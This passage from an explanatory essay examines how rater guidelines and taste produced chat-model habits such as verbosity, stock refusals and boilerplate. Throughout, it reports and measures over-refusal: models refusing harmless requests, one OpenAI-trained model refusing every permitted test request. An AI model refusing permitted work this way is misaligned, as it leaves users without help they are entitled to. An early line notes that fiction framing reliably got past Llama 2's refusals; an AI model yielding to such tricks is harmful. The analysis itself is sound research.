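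They add that refusing violent requests set in fiction stops people from using fiction as an easy way around the model's refusals. One of the people Meta asked to attack early versions of Llama 2 had reported that requests for a song, story or poem reliably produced content that the model otherwise withheld.

On this test, at least, most of Llama 2's extra caution did little to improve safety. Meta's system prompt raised the number of unsafe questions the model fully refused from 195 to 199 out of 200, and the model partly refused the rest with or without the prompt. The prompt also made it fully refuse 60 more safe questions. GPT-4 fully refused 195 of the unsafe questions too, but refused far fewer safe ones.

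Honesty is a better argument for reminders of being an AI. Someone who thinks a person, perhaps a doctor, is replying may trust the answer for the wrong reasons. This supports telling users once, and again whenever they ask or seem confused, but it hardly supports a reminder in an answer about films. Disclaimers about accuracy that appear on right and wrong answers alike can also make people less willing to rely on plain statements, without helping them identify which answers to check.

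Legal exposure probably mattered too. Many countries license people who give medical, financial or legal advice, and a company might fear liability if its product seemed to do their work. But this is an inference from the category name "unqualified advice", which sounds like a licensing term. Touvron and colleagues say they based their risk categories on the known limitations of language models.

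The safety argument also weakens as warnings become more common. Suppose that 2 in 100 medical questions come from users who need urgent care, and the model always warns them. If it also warns 5% of the other users, about 29% of its warnings are justified. If it warns 90% of the others, only about 2% are justified, and users have good reason to skip the warnings, even though one may eventually matter. Later models give far fewer medical disclaimers, which removes this problem but leaves fewer warnings for the people who need them.

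## Were raters told to reward length, lists and set phrases?

Early chat models often rambled, split plain answers into lists and repeated certain phrases. ChatGPT gave long-winded answers even though OpenAI's published instructions for raters discouraged them. In a later project, OpenAI told annotators exactly what a refusal should contain, and the trained models refused different requests in identical words.

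### OpenAI's rule against long answers

The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations list "Not giving overly long or rambling answers, or repeating information from the question" as helpful behaviour. A rater who prefers a rambling answer breaks this rule, so the label is a rater error.

The rule sets no limit, though, so raters must decide when an answer becomes "overly" long. If one answer about pruning roses takes 80 words, another takes 160 and neither rambles, the rule gives no reason to prefer either. A rater who picks the longer one because it seems more thorough is following her own taste rather than the guideline.

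The versions of the guidelines used in training may have lacked this rule. If they included it, it probably carried more weight, because Ouyang and colleagues count it as part of helpfulness, which those versions prioritized.

InstructGPT's contractors wrote short demonstrations, averaging 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts that contractors had written and 88 for prompts from customers. Many of these prompts probably called for short outputs. Still, a model that only imitated such examples would probably not learn to ramble, so the "long hedging answers to simple questions" that Ouyang and colleagues noticed more likely came from the comparisons or from the reinforcement learning that followed.

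### What OpenAI blamed for ChatGPT's verbosity

In its launch note for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI attributed these problems to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to over-optimisation, in which training pushes a model too far towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

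The first cause is rater taste. The launch note doesn't mention instructions, and the one relevant rule OpenAI has published discourages rewarding length. However, the public part of ChatGPT's guidelines covers only political and controversial topics, so outsiders can't rule out an unpublished line asking for detail. The note also describes InstructGPT as trained to "provide a detailed response". Trainers who knew that OpenAI valued detail may have been slow to call an answer too long.

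Taste and over-optimisation are compatible explanations, because raters' taste determines which way answers change and over-optimisation determines how far. Suppose reward rises by a points for each extra word, and the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The idealised formula given earlier then raises the average length by a · s² / β words. If raters prefer an answer that is 100 words longer in 52.5% of otherwise equal pairs, a is about 0.001. If s is 80 words and β is 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, an average of 200 words would grow to 520. Real raters would start to object before that, so the true increase should be smaller.

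A preference for length doesn't explain the repeated reminder as well, because a few more words about the user's question would lengthen the answer just as much. ChatGPT's trainers could consult model-written suggestions while writing demonstrations, and they may have copied phrases that earlier models already overused. OpenAI doesn't say whether they did.

### What OpenAssistant told its volunteers

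OpenAssistant, a project organised by the non-profit LAION, had volunteers write and rank answers for a public dataset. It published its full rules, the *Guidelines*, which give separate advice to people who write replies and people who rank them.

| Feature | Instruction to writers | Instruction to rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Keep replies concise", but include details that relate to the request and expand on it | Don't rank by length; penalise "superfluous details that make up a large part of the message" |
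| Markdown and structure | Use Markdown, a simple formatting code, for lists, tables and computer code; break up larger replies with paragraphs | Penalise replies that are hard to read through "lack of formatting" |
| Tone | "Talk in a friendly and approachable manner", politely and consistently | Rank by how well replies follow the guidelines |
| Reminders of being an AI | On high-risk topics, tell the user that, as a language model, the assistant can be wrong | Penalise replies without adequate warnings or caveats |

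OpenAssistant's rules for rankers are close to neutral on length. They forbid ranking a reply higher or lower because of its length, and they penalise padding only when it takes up much of the message. A reply with one needless sentence in ten is therefore neither penalised nor rewarded for that sentence. If rankers favoured long answers for their length, they broke the rules.

The rules on format are less balanced. Rankers may penalise a reply for too little formatting, but no rule tells them to penalise one for too much. A two-sentence answer is easy to read without bullet points, so a ranker who follows the rules literally wouldn't mark it down. Rankers might disagree about whether four plain paragraphs need more formatting. If some penalise the plain version and none penalises the list, lists will win more than half of these comparisons. This is a mild fault in the guidelines, although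 they tell writers how to format a list but never to turn prose into one.

Reminders that the assistant is an AI are a clearer case. OpenAssistant's volunteers were following instructions when they included one in an answer about medicine, law or chemistry. They were also instructed to explain, if a user insisted on hearing the assistant's opinion, that it has none by default. Both rules are conditional, so a reminder in an answer about films would go beyond them.

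Some of the project's practices conflicted with its written guidelines. A progress bar on the page where volunteers wrote replies was meant to encourage longer messages, although the guidelines called for concise ones. The organisers also removed messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model" because they suspected these had been pasted from ChatGPT. But the guidelines called for much the same reminder on risky topics, so the organisers could have removed correct replies that used those words.

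### Scoring length separately

A single overall rating doesn't show how much an answer's length influenced the rater. For its *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), NVIDIA had about 200 annotators score answers separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. It gave them definitions of each attribute, criteria for each score and worked examples. NVIDIA added these scores partly because models trained on OpenAssistant's data had given some answers that were too wordy and others that were oversimplified.

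A high verbosity score describes an answer without praising it. Annotators record the length, and the developer decides later whether to reward it. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a follow-up with about 1,000 annotators, NVIDIA ranked answers in one stage of training by

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Verbosity has no weight in this sum, so an answer can gain from length only if length raises the other scores.

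The two datasets give very different pictures of how much it does.

| Measure | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in characters | 497 | 1,493 |
| Average verbosity score | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Correlation of verbosity with helpfulness | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of answer length with helpfulness | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Squaring the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness gives the share of variation they have in common, which is about 6.5% in the first dataset and 0.4% in the second. *HelpSteer2* interprets the drop as a sign that verbosity influenced its annotators less.

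The wording of the guidelines is an unlikely cause, because NVIDIA based the second set of guidelines mainly on the first. It did clarify how the rules applied to edge cases, use at least three annotators per answer and discard about half of all annotations, but the answers had also changed. The first dataset's answers were terse, and a few more words often improve a terse answer. Extra words help less once most answers are three times as long, so the same annotators could have produced both correlations without any change in taste.

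Even with written definitions, annotators found it hard to agree on verbosity. After NVIDIA's improvements, agreement between HelpSteer2's annotators was 0.54 for verbosity and 0.71 for helpfulness, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. InstructGPT's raters had only the phrase "overly long", so they probably disagreed about which responses it described.

A separate score for verbosity also shows when a developer has chosen long answers. For most of the HelpSteer tests, NVIDIA trained a model to follow requested scores and then requested the maximum, 4, for all five attributes, including verbosity. Its answers averaged 1,193 characters, compared with 604 for a version trained without any scores. When the team left verbosity out of the training, the average was still 1,022, so the other attributes, or the training data in general, had lengthened the answers more than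 the request for verbosity did.

### Do people prefer long answers without instructions?

People often reward length without being told to. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what participants said they valued in AI answers with what their ratings rewarded. Length carried more weight in the ratings than any other feature, although the survey never mentioned it. In their own words, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity.

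Individual taste in length seems fairly stable. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Requests for shorter answers in the same conversation, after the ratings, had no detectable link with that weight (p = 0.54). A developer who hires a few dozen raters could therefore get a wordier or terser model depending on whom it hires.

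Public voting sites also collect preferences without a guideline. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a site run by the French government where people compare models on prompts of their choice. It warns that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or have more emojis, and argues that many such effects reflect tendencies in human judgment rather than annotation errors. This is almost true by definition, because voters have no instructions to depart from. The paper doesn't measure the effect on the site's own votes.

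The preference is often small where researchers have measured it. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that the two could not be told apart by length alone. The calculation above suggests that a preference this small can still have a large effect after training.

Format can matter about as much as length. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a method that finds features of answers, states them in plain words and weights each by how well it predicts people's choices. In Anthropic's public comparisons, "is structured with clear, distinct sections" had a weight of 0.206, the second highest after educational content among features that made an answer more likely to win. In SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit, "is longer and more detailed" had a weight of 0.170.

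Reddit gives its voters no annotation guideline, and Anthropic's workers had only the broad instructions described earlier, with no known rule about sections. The preference for structure in Anthropic's data therefore looks like the workers' own taste. They may partly have been choosing better answers, since someone who organises a reply into sections has usually thought about it. The weights don't show how much of the preference was for structure itself and how much was for better answers.

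*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tried to find the individual labels in Anthropic's data that favoured length. The method estimates how each training label affects a reward model's judgments on a test set, here built around concise answers. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, then judged the suspect pairs again without seeing the original labels. The paper concludes that biased labels are not uncommon in the data, but acknowledges that this judgment can depend on how a person interprets "helpful". Because Anthropic's instructions were so loose, a label may have followed them even if four other people reject it.

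Reward models can exaggerate these preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they overrate length and needless bullet points, among other features, and suggests that structured answers may be overrepresented among those that annotators preferred. Language models used as judges can also favor these features. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test cases, and in 248 of those it picked the longer answer over the concise one that people preferred.

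A rule that favoured short answers would create a new fault, because some questions need long ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a test of two methods for weakening the link between reward and length. Both made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where length matters and annotators favoured the longer answer. OpenAssistant's rule, which ignores length and penalises heavy padding, avoids this problem in theory, but rankers have to recognise the padding.

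### A refusal worth seven points

For refusals, by contrast, OpenAI did specify the form of the answer. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified version of the instructions that researchers write for safety annotators. When a model should flatly refuse, a reply with a short apology and a statement of inability earns 7 out of 7. Each undesirable quality, such as judgmental language, lowers the score by a point. A reply with disallowed content gets 1.

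The human annotators in the experiment worked from similar guidance, which also included marking down excessively verbose refusals. The researchers' own list of faults for the same kind of request includes references to a safety policy and any content beyond a brief refusal. The table uses the simplified rule to score invented replies to a request for bomb-making instructions, with one point off for each fault.

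| Reply | Faults | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | None | 7 |
| The same, with a sentence on the danger to bystanders | Extra content | 6 |
| The same, with that sentence and a mention of company policy | Extra content, policy reference | 5 |
| The same, with both and "Your request is shameful" | Extra content, policy reference, judgment | 4 |
| Working instructions | Disallowed content | 1 |

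The top reply doesn't mention bombs, so it would also earn 7 as an answer to a request for malware. Any sentence about the particular request would count as extra content and lower the score by a point. The same short reply is therefore the best possible answer to every request of this kind, and annotators who apply the rule correctly will reward uniform refusals.

One model trained on the annotators' labels answered a request for malicious code and a request for a bomb with the same sentence, "Sorry, but I can't help you with that." In a smaller version of the experiment, a model trained this way used the ideal style for 93.8% of the requests it should have refused, while a model trained only to be helpful never used it.

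The rule gives "I'm sorry" and "My apologies" the same score, so it doesn't determine the exact wording. Under the idealised formula, answers with equal rewards keep the relative frequencies they had in the starting model. But a reward model rarely gives two wordings exactly the same score, and training can amplify a tiny difference in reward, as with hedging. So although the instruction explains the template, the habit of using one exact sentence probably comes from training.

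OpenAI had a practical reason for such a narrow rule. Mu and colleagues write that instructions must be specific enough for different annotators to reach the same judgment. People can easily agree on whether a reply contains an apology but would agree less often on whether an explanation is thoughtful, so a rule that allowed more varied refusals would probably have produced less consistent labels.

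The seven-point reply is flawed by the standard Anthropic adopted in 2022, because it gives no reason for refusing. Under OpenAI's rule, a reply that gives a reason loses a point. A user who finds the short refusal curt is objecting to what OpenAI asked for, so if the refusal is flawed, the fault is in the guideline.

That verdict applies to the experiment. Mu and colleagues built it around an example policy that they say does not reflect any real one, so it can't establish where ChatGPT's stock refusals came from. It is still some evidence about OpenAI's practice, because the annotators had spent several months labelling similar prompts under similar instructions.

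For conversations about self-harm, the policy asked for a gentler refusal, which also had required parts: an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state, and gentle encouragement to seek help. Mu and colleagues print replies to one such message from two models, one trained on the annotators' labels and the other with an AI grader. Both replies include the words "feeling this way" in an apology.

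## Who is at fault when the instructions say nothing?

OpenAI's instructions for safety raters prescribed the form of a refusal in detail but left out a percentage, and the first model trained on the labels refused every permitted request in the test set. It is hard to say whether a gap like this is a fault in the guidelines or an error by the raters, because the raters had no rule to follow or break. Mu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, write that raters with underspecified instructions may have to rely on personal biases, which can make a model overly cautious or judgmental.

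### A phone number for one country

When ranking answers about self-harm, for example, some annotators favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

An annotator who chose an answer with a hotline number had a good reason, since a person in danger needs someone to call. Whether she chose badly depends on where the user lives, which the conversation may not reveal, and on whether anyone had asked her to consider it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that contractors' value judgments may depend on their beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal history. They suggested having several people label the same examples to find where they disagree. That would expose the hotline preference only if some of the raters thought about users abroad.

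Under the policy in the published experiment, the ideal answer in a conversation about self-harm provides no specific resources, and the researchers classed a reply with the US number as "less good". Read literally, the policy would also penalize a reply that gave the right number to a user who had just said she lives in Chicago.

Raters' taste may not fully explain the habit either. The reply with the US number came from a model trained only to be helpful, on comparison data that contained no requests for unsafe content. The model probably learned the number elsewhere, perhaps from American web pages, so correcting the safety raters' labels might not have removed it.

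### The missing percentage

In the over-refusal case, the raters were experienced and had detailed guidelines, including the seven-point scale for refusals. A moderation model had helped select the conversations they worked on. Some ended in requests that the policy banned, while others ended in requests that were harmless or only looked dangerous, which the model was supposed to answer. For each conversation, a rater drew four answers from a model and scored them from 1 to 7. The rater also copied or wrote an ideal answer, and the team counted it as a 7 when it turned the scores into comparisons.

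Under the instructions, raters had to replace some of the four answers if their scores were too similar. But the original instructions didn't specify how many permitted requests should have a refusal among the four, as an example of a bad answer. A rater could give varied scores without including a refusal, as in these invented scores for "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program.

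| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The right command, with an explanation | 7 |
| The right command and nothing else | 5 |
| A command for the wrong operating system | 3 |
| A complaint about the word "kill", then a wrong command | 2 |

Each score is sensible, and the scores vary widely. But none of the comparisons pairs an answer with a refusal, so the reward model can't learn from them that refusing this question is bad.

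By the human labels, the training prompts included 2,679 permitted requests and the same number that called for a flat refusal. Only a third of the permitted requests had a refusal marked as bad, which fits Mu and colleagues' report that good refusals outnumbered bad ones three to one. The trained model then refused every permitted request in the test set and received a "perfect" score on safety.

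The imbalance had such a large effect because the reward model gave refusals of permitted requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. On banned requests, a refusal was the best possible answer. So a model that always refused lost little on permitted requests and did very well on banned ones, without having to tell the two kinds of request apart.

The formula given earlier shows how large this effect could be in the worst case. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish the two kinds of request and learns to prefer refusals three to one. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000. A model that initially refused one request in a thousand would then refuse about 98% of them.

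The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's data. The other 99% could do little to correct the imbalance, because it contained no requests for unsafe content and so presumably few refusals of any kind. Most of what the reward model learned about refusing must have come from that 1%.

To repair the data, the team replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers to each permitted request with a refusal from a list of about 50 it had compiled by hand. A second model, trained on the changed data, no longer refused everything.

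Rater error is a poor explanation, because the repair didn't require reversing any rater's judgment. The problem was which answers the raters had compared, so checking labels one by one would have revealed nothing wrong. A rater working on one conversation at a time also couldn't see a ratio across thousands. OpenAI reviewed a sample of labels every week to look for gaps in the instructions, but the team discovered this gap only after training had finished.

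It is hard to fault the raters who left out bad refusals, because nobody had told them that these mattered more than the many other kinds of bad answer. Some raters evidently thought of them, since a third of the permitted requests did have one. The others had the means to produce them too, because OpenAI gave raters prompts that made the model produce particular kinds of answer, including perfect refusals. But the instructions asked only for "diverse" answers, and the team had to keep explaining, with examples, what it meant by that.

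### What remained after the repair

Mu and colleagues compared the repaired model with one trained without safety data and with one trained by their own method, rule-based rewards. That method uses short statements about an answer, for example that it contains an apology or judgmental language. An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

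R_total(x, y) = R_help(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

Here φᵢ(x, y) is a feature of answer y to prompt x, usually the grader's probability for one statement, and wᵢ is its weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt, one ideal and the others flawed in ways they had chosen. They then adjusted the weights to reduce

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

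This quantity is zero when the better answer's reward is at least one unit higher. Because the researchers requested the bad answers themselves, the supply of bad refusals no longer depended on how a rater understood "diverse". The rules also directly lowered the model's reward whenever it refused a permitted request in training. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to tune the grader's prompts.

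| Training | Permitted requests not refused, human evaluation | Answers without disallowed content, human evaluation | Permitted requests not refused, automatic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 98.1% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| With raters' safety labels, after the repair | 84.7% | 100% | 84.4% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% | 95.0% |

The human evaluators were researchers on the team. They knew the policy well but did not know which model had written each answer. Their results are more persuasive than the automatic ones because the automatic check used the same kind of statements that had trained the rule-based model.

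Even after the repair, the model trained on raters' labels refused about 15% of permitted requests. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it replied that it couldn't assist. On OpenAI's combined score, which gives equal weight to safety and to answering permitted requests, it scored 91.7, compared with 95.8 for the model without safety data and 97.1 for the rule-based model. A developer more worried about dangerous answers than needless refusals might still prefer the model trained on raters' labels, because it produced no disallowed content.

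The missing percentage no longer explains these refusals well, since every permitted request now had a refusal marked as bad. Another possible cause is disagreement about which requests the policy permitted. Raters' labels matched only 85% of the automatic labels for permitted requests, and a rater who thinks a request is banned will correctly give a refusal full marks. The rule-based model used the automatic labels, so its advantage may come partly from a different boundary between permitted and banned requests.

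Separate results on XSTest, Röttger and colleagues' set of safe questions that sound dangerous, support the same conclusion. The repaired model refused 4.5% of the 198 XSTest questions that OpenAI used, or about nine. The human evaluation, which included these questions, found roughly 40 refusals of permitted requests in all. If the two counts are comparable, most of the refusals came from the other permitted requests, to which a written policy is hardest to apply. Those were messages from real users that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe but the researchers judged acceptable.

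### What the author of a rule could have known

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters answer as the designers would. If the designers never considered a question, the raters have no answer to reproduce, and it makes little sense to blame them for giving the wrong one. The designers also know what the data is for, can see all of it and can change the instructions, so they are responsible at least for the gaps they could have foreseen.

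By 2024, OpenAI had reason to foresee needless refusals. It wrote in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that after RLHF its models still sometimes behaved in undesired ways on prompts "where instructions to labelers were underspecified". It also wrote that an early version of GPT-4 refused innocuous requests and hedged too much, but didn't say that gaps in the instructions had caused this. OpenAI had also told contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of prompt, so the needless refusals could have come from that rule or from missing limits on it.

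For the final version of GPT-4, OpenAI added a reward from an AI grader, which classified answers with a written rubric. The model could earn this reward by refusing harmful requests or by not refusing requests known to be safe. OpenAI had its models rewrite banned requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible, and used the grader to make sure GPT-4 didn't refuse those.

The company therefore knew a year before Mu and colleagues' paper that safety training could produce needless refusals, and that permitted requests needed their own reward. It could have foreseen the result of the missing percentage, though the exact cause was less obvious. The hotline problem was easier to anticipate because ChatGPT had users worldwide.

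*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on labelling pairs of sentences, also places much of the responsibility on the designer. It treats underspecified guidelines as a frequent design flaw that clearer instructions can fix, and distinguishes them from texts that have more than one reasonable reading. The missing percentage was a design flaw of this kind. The hotline case is only partly one, because raters told to consider the user's country may still not know which country it is.

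Some developers leave gaps on purpose. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic explained that it gave its crowdworkers loose instructions because it hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. A rater who follows her intuition under such instructions is doing what the developer wanted. If raters' intuitions favour something the developer dislikes, the developer is still responsible for choosing to rely on them.

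Those intuitions also favoured some principles over others. Buyl and colleagues looked at pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data where two principles favoured different answers, and counted which principle the human choice agreed with. Choices agreed most with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness and obedience ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data collected to reduce harm. So a developer who doesn't tell raters how to resolve such conflicts can't count on their choices to cancel out, and training may amplify whichever principles they favour.

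### Why more text does not close every gap

The best argument against blaming guideline writers for every gap is that nobody can write a complete guideline. Buyl and colleagues quote the jurist Aharon Barak, who argued that "society cannot attain the rule of law without a measure of discretion". They use "discretion" for the freedom raters have when principles conflict or give no guidance. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that when all the relevant principles agree, a rater who chooses against them is better described as misreading or ignoring the text than as using discretion.

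Adding a principle should leave fewer pairs that the guideline doesn't cover, but Buyl and colleagues expect it to produce more conflicts as well. Making principles narrower reduces conflicts but may reopen gaps. Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer answers that give a person in danger someone to call, and later tells them to avoid contact details that may be wrong for the user. Each rule is reasonable and settles some cases, but they conflict on the US hotline number, so the rater must again use her own judgment.

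An experiment on content moderation suggests that adding detail to rules helps most at the start. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) had an AI model audit 37,286 moderation decisions from a large Reddit forum under three versions of the same rules. They counted a decision as ambiguous if the model judged that the rules could also support the opposite decision.

| Version of the rules | Ambiguous decisions |
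|---|---|
| Headings only | 18.2% |
| Headings with short descriptions and examples | 8.8% |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 7.4% |

Short descriptions of the rules removed about half of the ambiguity, and the full text removed little more. For decisions to take a post down, ambiguity fell from 32.0% to 10.2% with the short descriptions and stayed there with the full text. Moderators had refined these rules for over a decade, so a new guideline might remove less ambiguity. The measurements also depend on one AI auditor, although its verdicts correlated fairly well with those of 121 people on a sample of 30 cases (0.66, where 1 is perfect).

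O'Herlihy and Català, who work at Reddit, defend some vagueness as deliberate. Broad rules let moderators deal with situations that nobody anticipated, and very specific ones can create loopholes. In other Reddit data, they studied cases in which a moderation model left up a post that human moderators removed. Their audit found that the written rules could support the model's decision in about 80% of these cases. The moderators may have been applying unwritten norms or choosing between two permissible outcomes. Similarly, a chat developer who counts every departure from its own labels as a rater error would wrongly blame raters when the guidelines permit either answer.

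Even OpenAI's long Model Spec leaves much to interpretation. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time judge whether 5,000 answers complied with the spec. Pairs of models agreed on 68–77% of the answers. Corrected for chance, overall agreement was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the text rather than to oversights.

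In one disputed case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan risk, and the model replied that it had no access to such methods but could offer a simplified example for learning. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted this answer, but OpenAI's o3 classed it as financial advice and flagged the lack of a disclaimer that the model was not a licensed professional. Human raters could disagree in the same way, and the developer's choice of raters would then help determine whether the finished model adds the disclaimer.

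Another case involved a gap in the strict sense. Several OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defence, and some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect herself. The graders judged all the answers compliant, although some were clearly more useful. Anthropic's red-teaming instructions had a similar gap in 2022.

The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so graders would presumably agree more often on ordinary requests. But other documents also produce low agreement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a study in which interpreters of the same list of principles agreed only 73% of the time. The study concluded that principles can't be evaluated separately from whoever applies them.

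Longer instructions can also cause mistakes. Mu and colleagues observed that language models were more accurate when asked one specific question, such as whether an answer contains an apology, than when asked to rate an answer under a large policy. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a language model labelled people's occupations from texts that sometimes lacked the necessary information. Adding one sentence to its instructions substantially changed how often it supplied an unsupported label. When the instructions included a threat of evaluation, it declined to give a label in 49.8% of cases, down from 67.7%. These results are for AI graders, and human raters may respond differently, but people can also overlook a rule on page 30 or read too much into a warning.

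### How far an author should look

No author can foresee every gap, but some gaps are cheap to find. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* describes one way to look for them before collecting labels, which is to have a panel of language models judge whether an answer complies with a rule. If a share p of the panel says yes, the ambiguity is the entropy of the panel's verdicts:

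H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The value is 0 when the panel is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly. A split of nine to one gives about 0.47. The author can then rewrite the rules that have high values, or tell raters how to interpret them.

Disagreement among trained models can serve the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models' answers to difficult requests. By majority vote of the graders, all five models broke the Model Spec in 0.7% of cases where their answers were similar and 9.7% of cases where they differed widely. The researchers interpreted many of these joint failures as signs of contradictions or unclear wording in the Spec.

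OpenAI could hardly have run such checks for InstructGPT in early 2022, when no model could reliably judge an answer against a long policy. As the checks become easier to run, an author has less excuse for a gap that they would have revealed. Models trained mostly on American text might still all approve of the US hotline number, so the author would also need to ask people in other countries.

Raters can help too, if developers let them report that the instructions don't settle a case. Buyl and colleagues call for datasets that record such decisions and the reasons for them. A note reading "I chose this because it gives a number to call" would have made the hotline problem easy to spot. It would not have revealed the missing percentage, because each rater saw only her own four answers and only OpenAI could count the refusals across all raters.

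## Do the flaws disappear when the instructions are rewritten or a model does the rating?

A developer who suspects that its instructions caused a flaw can rewrite them, or it can have a language model apply written rules in place of human raters. Either change is a rough test of where the flaw came from. If the flaw fades under new wording, the old wording probably caused it, and human raters' mistakes can't explain a flaw that appears without any human raters. Developers have tried both changes since 2022, but they usually changed the model, the data and the training method at the same time.

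### Boilerplate without human raters

For Constitutional AI, the December 2022 project described earlier, Anthropic replaced human judgments of harm with an AI grader's. A model wrote two replies to each of about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. For each pair, the researchers drew one of 16 written principles at random and asked the grader which reply fitted it better. Under one principle, the grader was to choose the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers trained the reward model on the grader's choices and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.

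Bai and colleagues found that too much of this training could make models overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or lead them to add stock comfort to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model said no, explained why the idea is harmful, and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

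No human had compared such replies for harm, so careless raters can't explain the habit, but the quoted principle might. A friendly person is slightly more likely to add a kind sentence, and the principle gives no reason to reject one that is irrelevant to the question. A grader choosing between two harmless replies could therefore apply the principle correctly and pick the more comforting one. The word "ethical" could similarly favor harshness, since a fierce condemnation of racism may look more ethical than a calm one. The team also kept the training settings of its April paper, including the very weak KL penalty, which did little to stop a mild preference from growing.

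This is only a plausible reading, because Bai and colleagues did not trace either habit to a particular principle. An AI grader can also misapply a rule, and using one doesn't completely remove the influence of human taste. Humans still supplied the helpfulness labels, and in one version of the experiment the grader was a model trained on human feedback.

The researchers then rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive replies, and the behaviour seemed to improve. They judged this by reading samples and published no counts. They reported that using many principles instead of one and making the grader's labels less certain also seemed to help.

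The wording of the principles was not the only cause, since making the labels less certain also had an effect. When the grader reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave its choice a probability near 100%, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. The team therefore kept the principles the same but forced every such label into the range from 40% to 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.99 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6 in favor of the preferred reply, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.4.

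### A rule against hedging

Three years after InstructGPT, Moonshot AI wrote rules that rewarded the opposite qualities. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), prints the rubrics that a critic model used to judge answers on open-ended tasks. The core rubrics favour short answers without long lists, flattery or remarks about the question itself. They also call for a single definite choice where the user expects one. Two stricter rules ban opening compliments, such as "Good question!", and any sentence explaining why the answer is good.

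Moonshot's researchers acknowledge that the model may overstate its certainty on ambiguous or subjective questions, because their strict rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging phrases like "I might be wrong" and their rubrics reward decisive answers. Yet neither of the two strict rules they print mentions disclaimers or hedging. The closest one bans self-praise, which is nearly the opposite of "I might be wrong". The printed list may be incomplete, in which case the overconfidence comes from a fault in the guidelines. Or the critic may treat every remark about an answer's quality as forbidden, in which case it comes from a grading error.

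If the prohibition was in the rules, it has the same defect as OpenAI's instruction to reward humility, because neither makes the reward depend on whether doubt is warranted. The critic would rightly mark down InstructGPT's list of things that might happen to the pumpkin, but it would also mark down "I might be wrong" in a guess about a rare disease.

*Kimi K2* describes another pressure on style besides the rubrics. Moonshot set a maximum length for each type of task, then cut off and penalised answers that exceeded it. That penalty can encourage a model to drop caveats even if no rubric mentions them. Moonshot also kept retraining the critic on tasks with checkable answers. This may have taught it to mark down some confident mistakes, though such tasks offer less guidance on questions that have no agreed answer.

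The report doesn't give the number of overconfident answers, so readers can't tell how serious the side effect was. Users seem to have liked the model. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public voting site, after more than 3,000 blind votes. But voters on such sites may favour confident answers.

A rule can also be too vague to help. *CARE* (2026) describes a method in which a language model revises a rubric by comparing the trained model's answers with better ones. Its prompt recommends asking whether an answer avoids unsolicited moral disclaimers unrelated to the task, such as human rights warnings, rather than whether it avoids "unnecessary disclaimers". A grader with the narrower rule can accept a relevant warning about a drug dose, but it would probably miss needless disclaimers that aren't moral, such as advice to consult a professional about a haircut.

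### What OpenAI changed in its Model Spec

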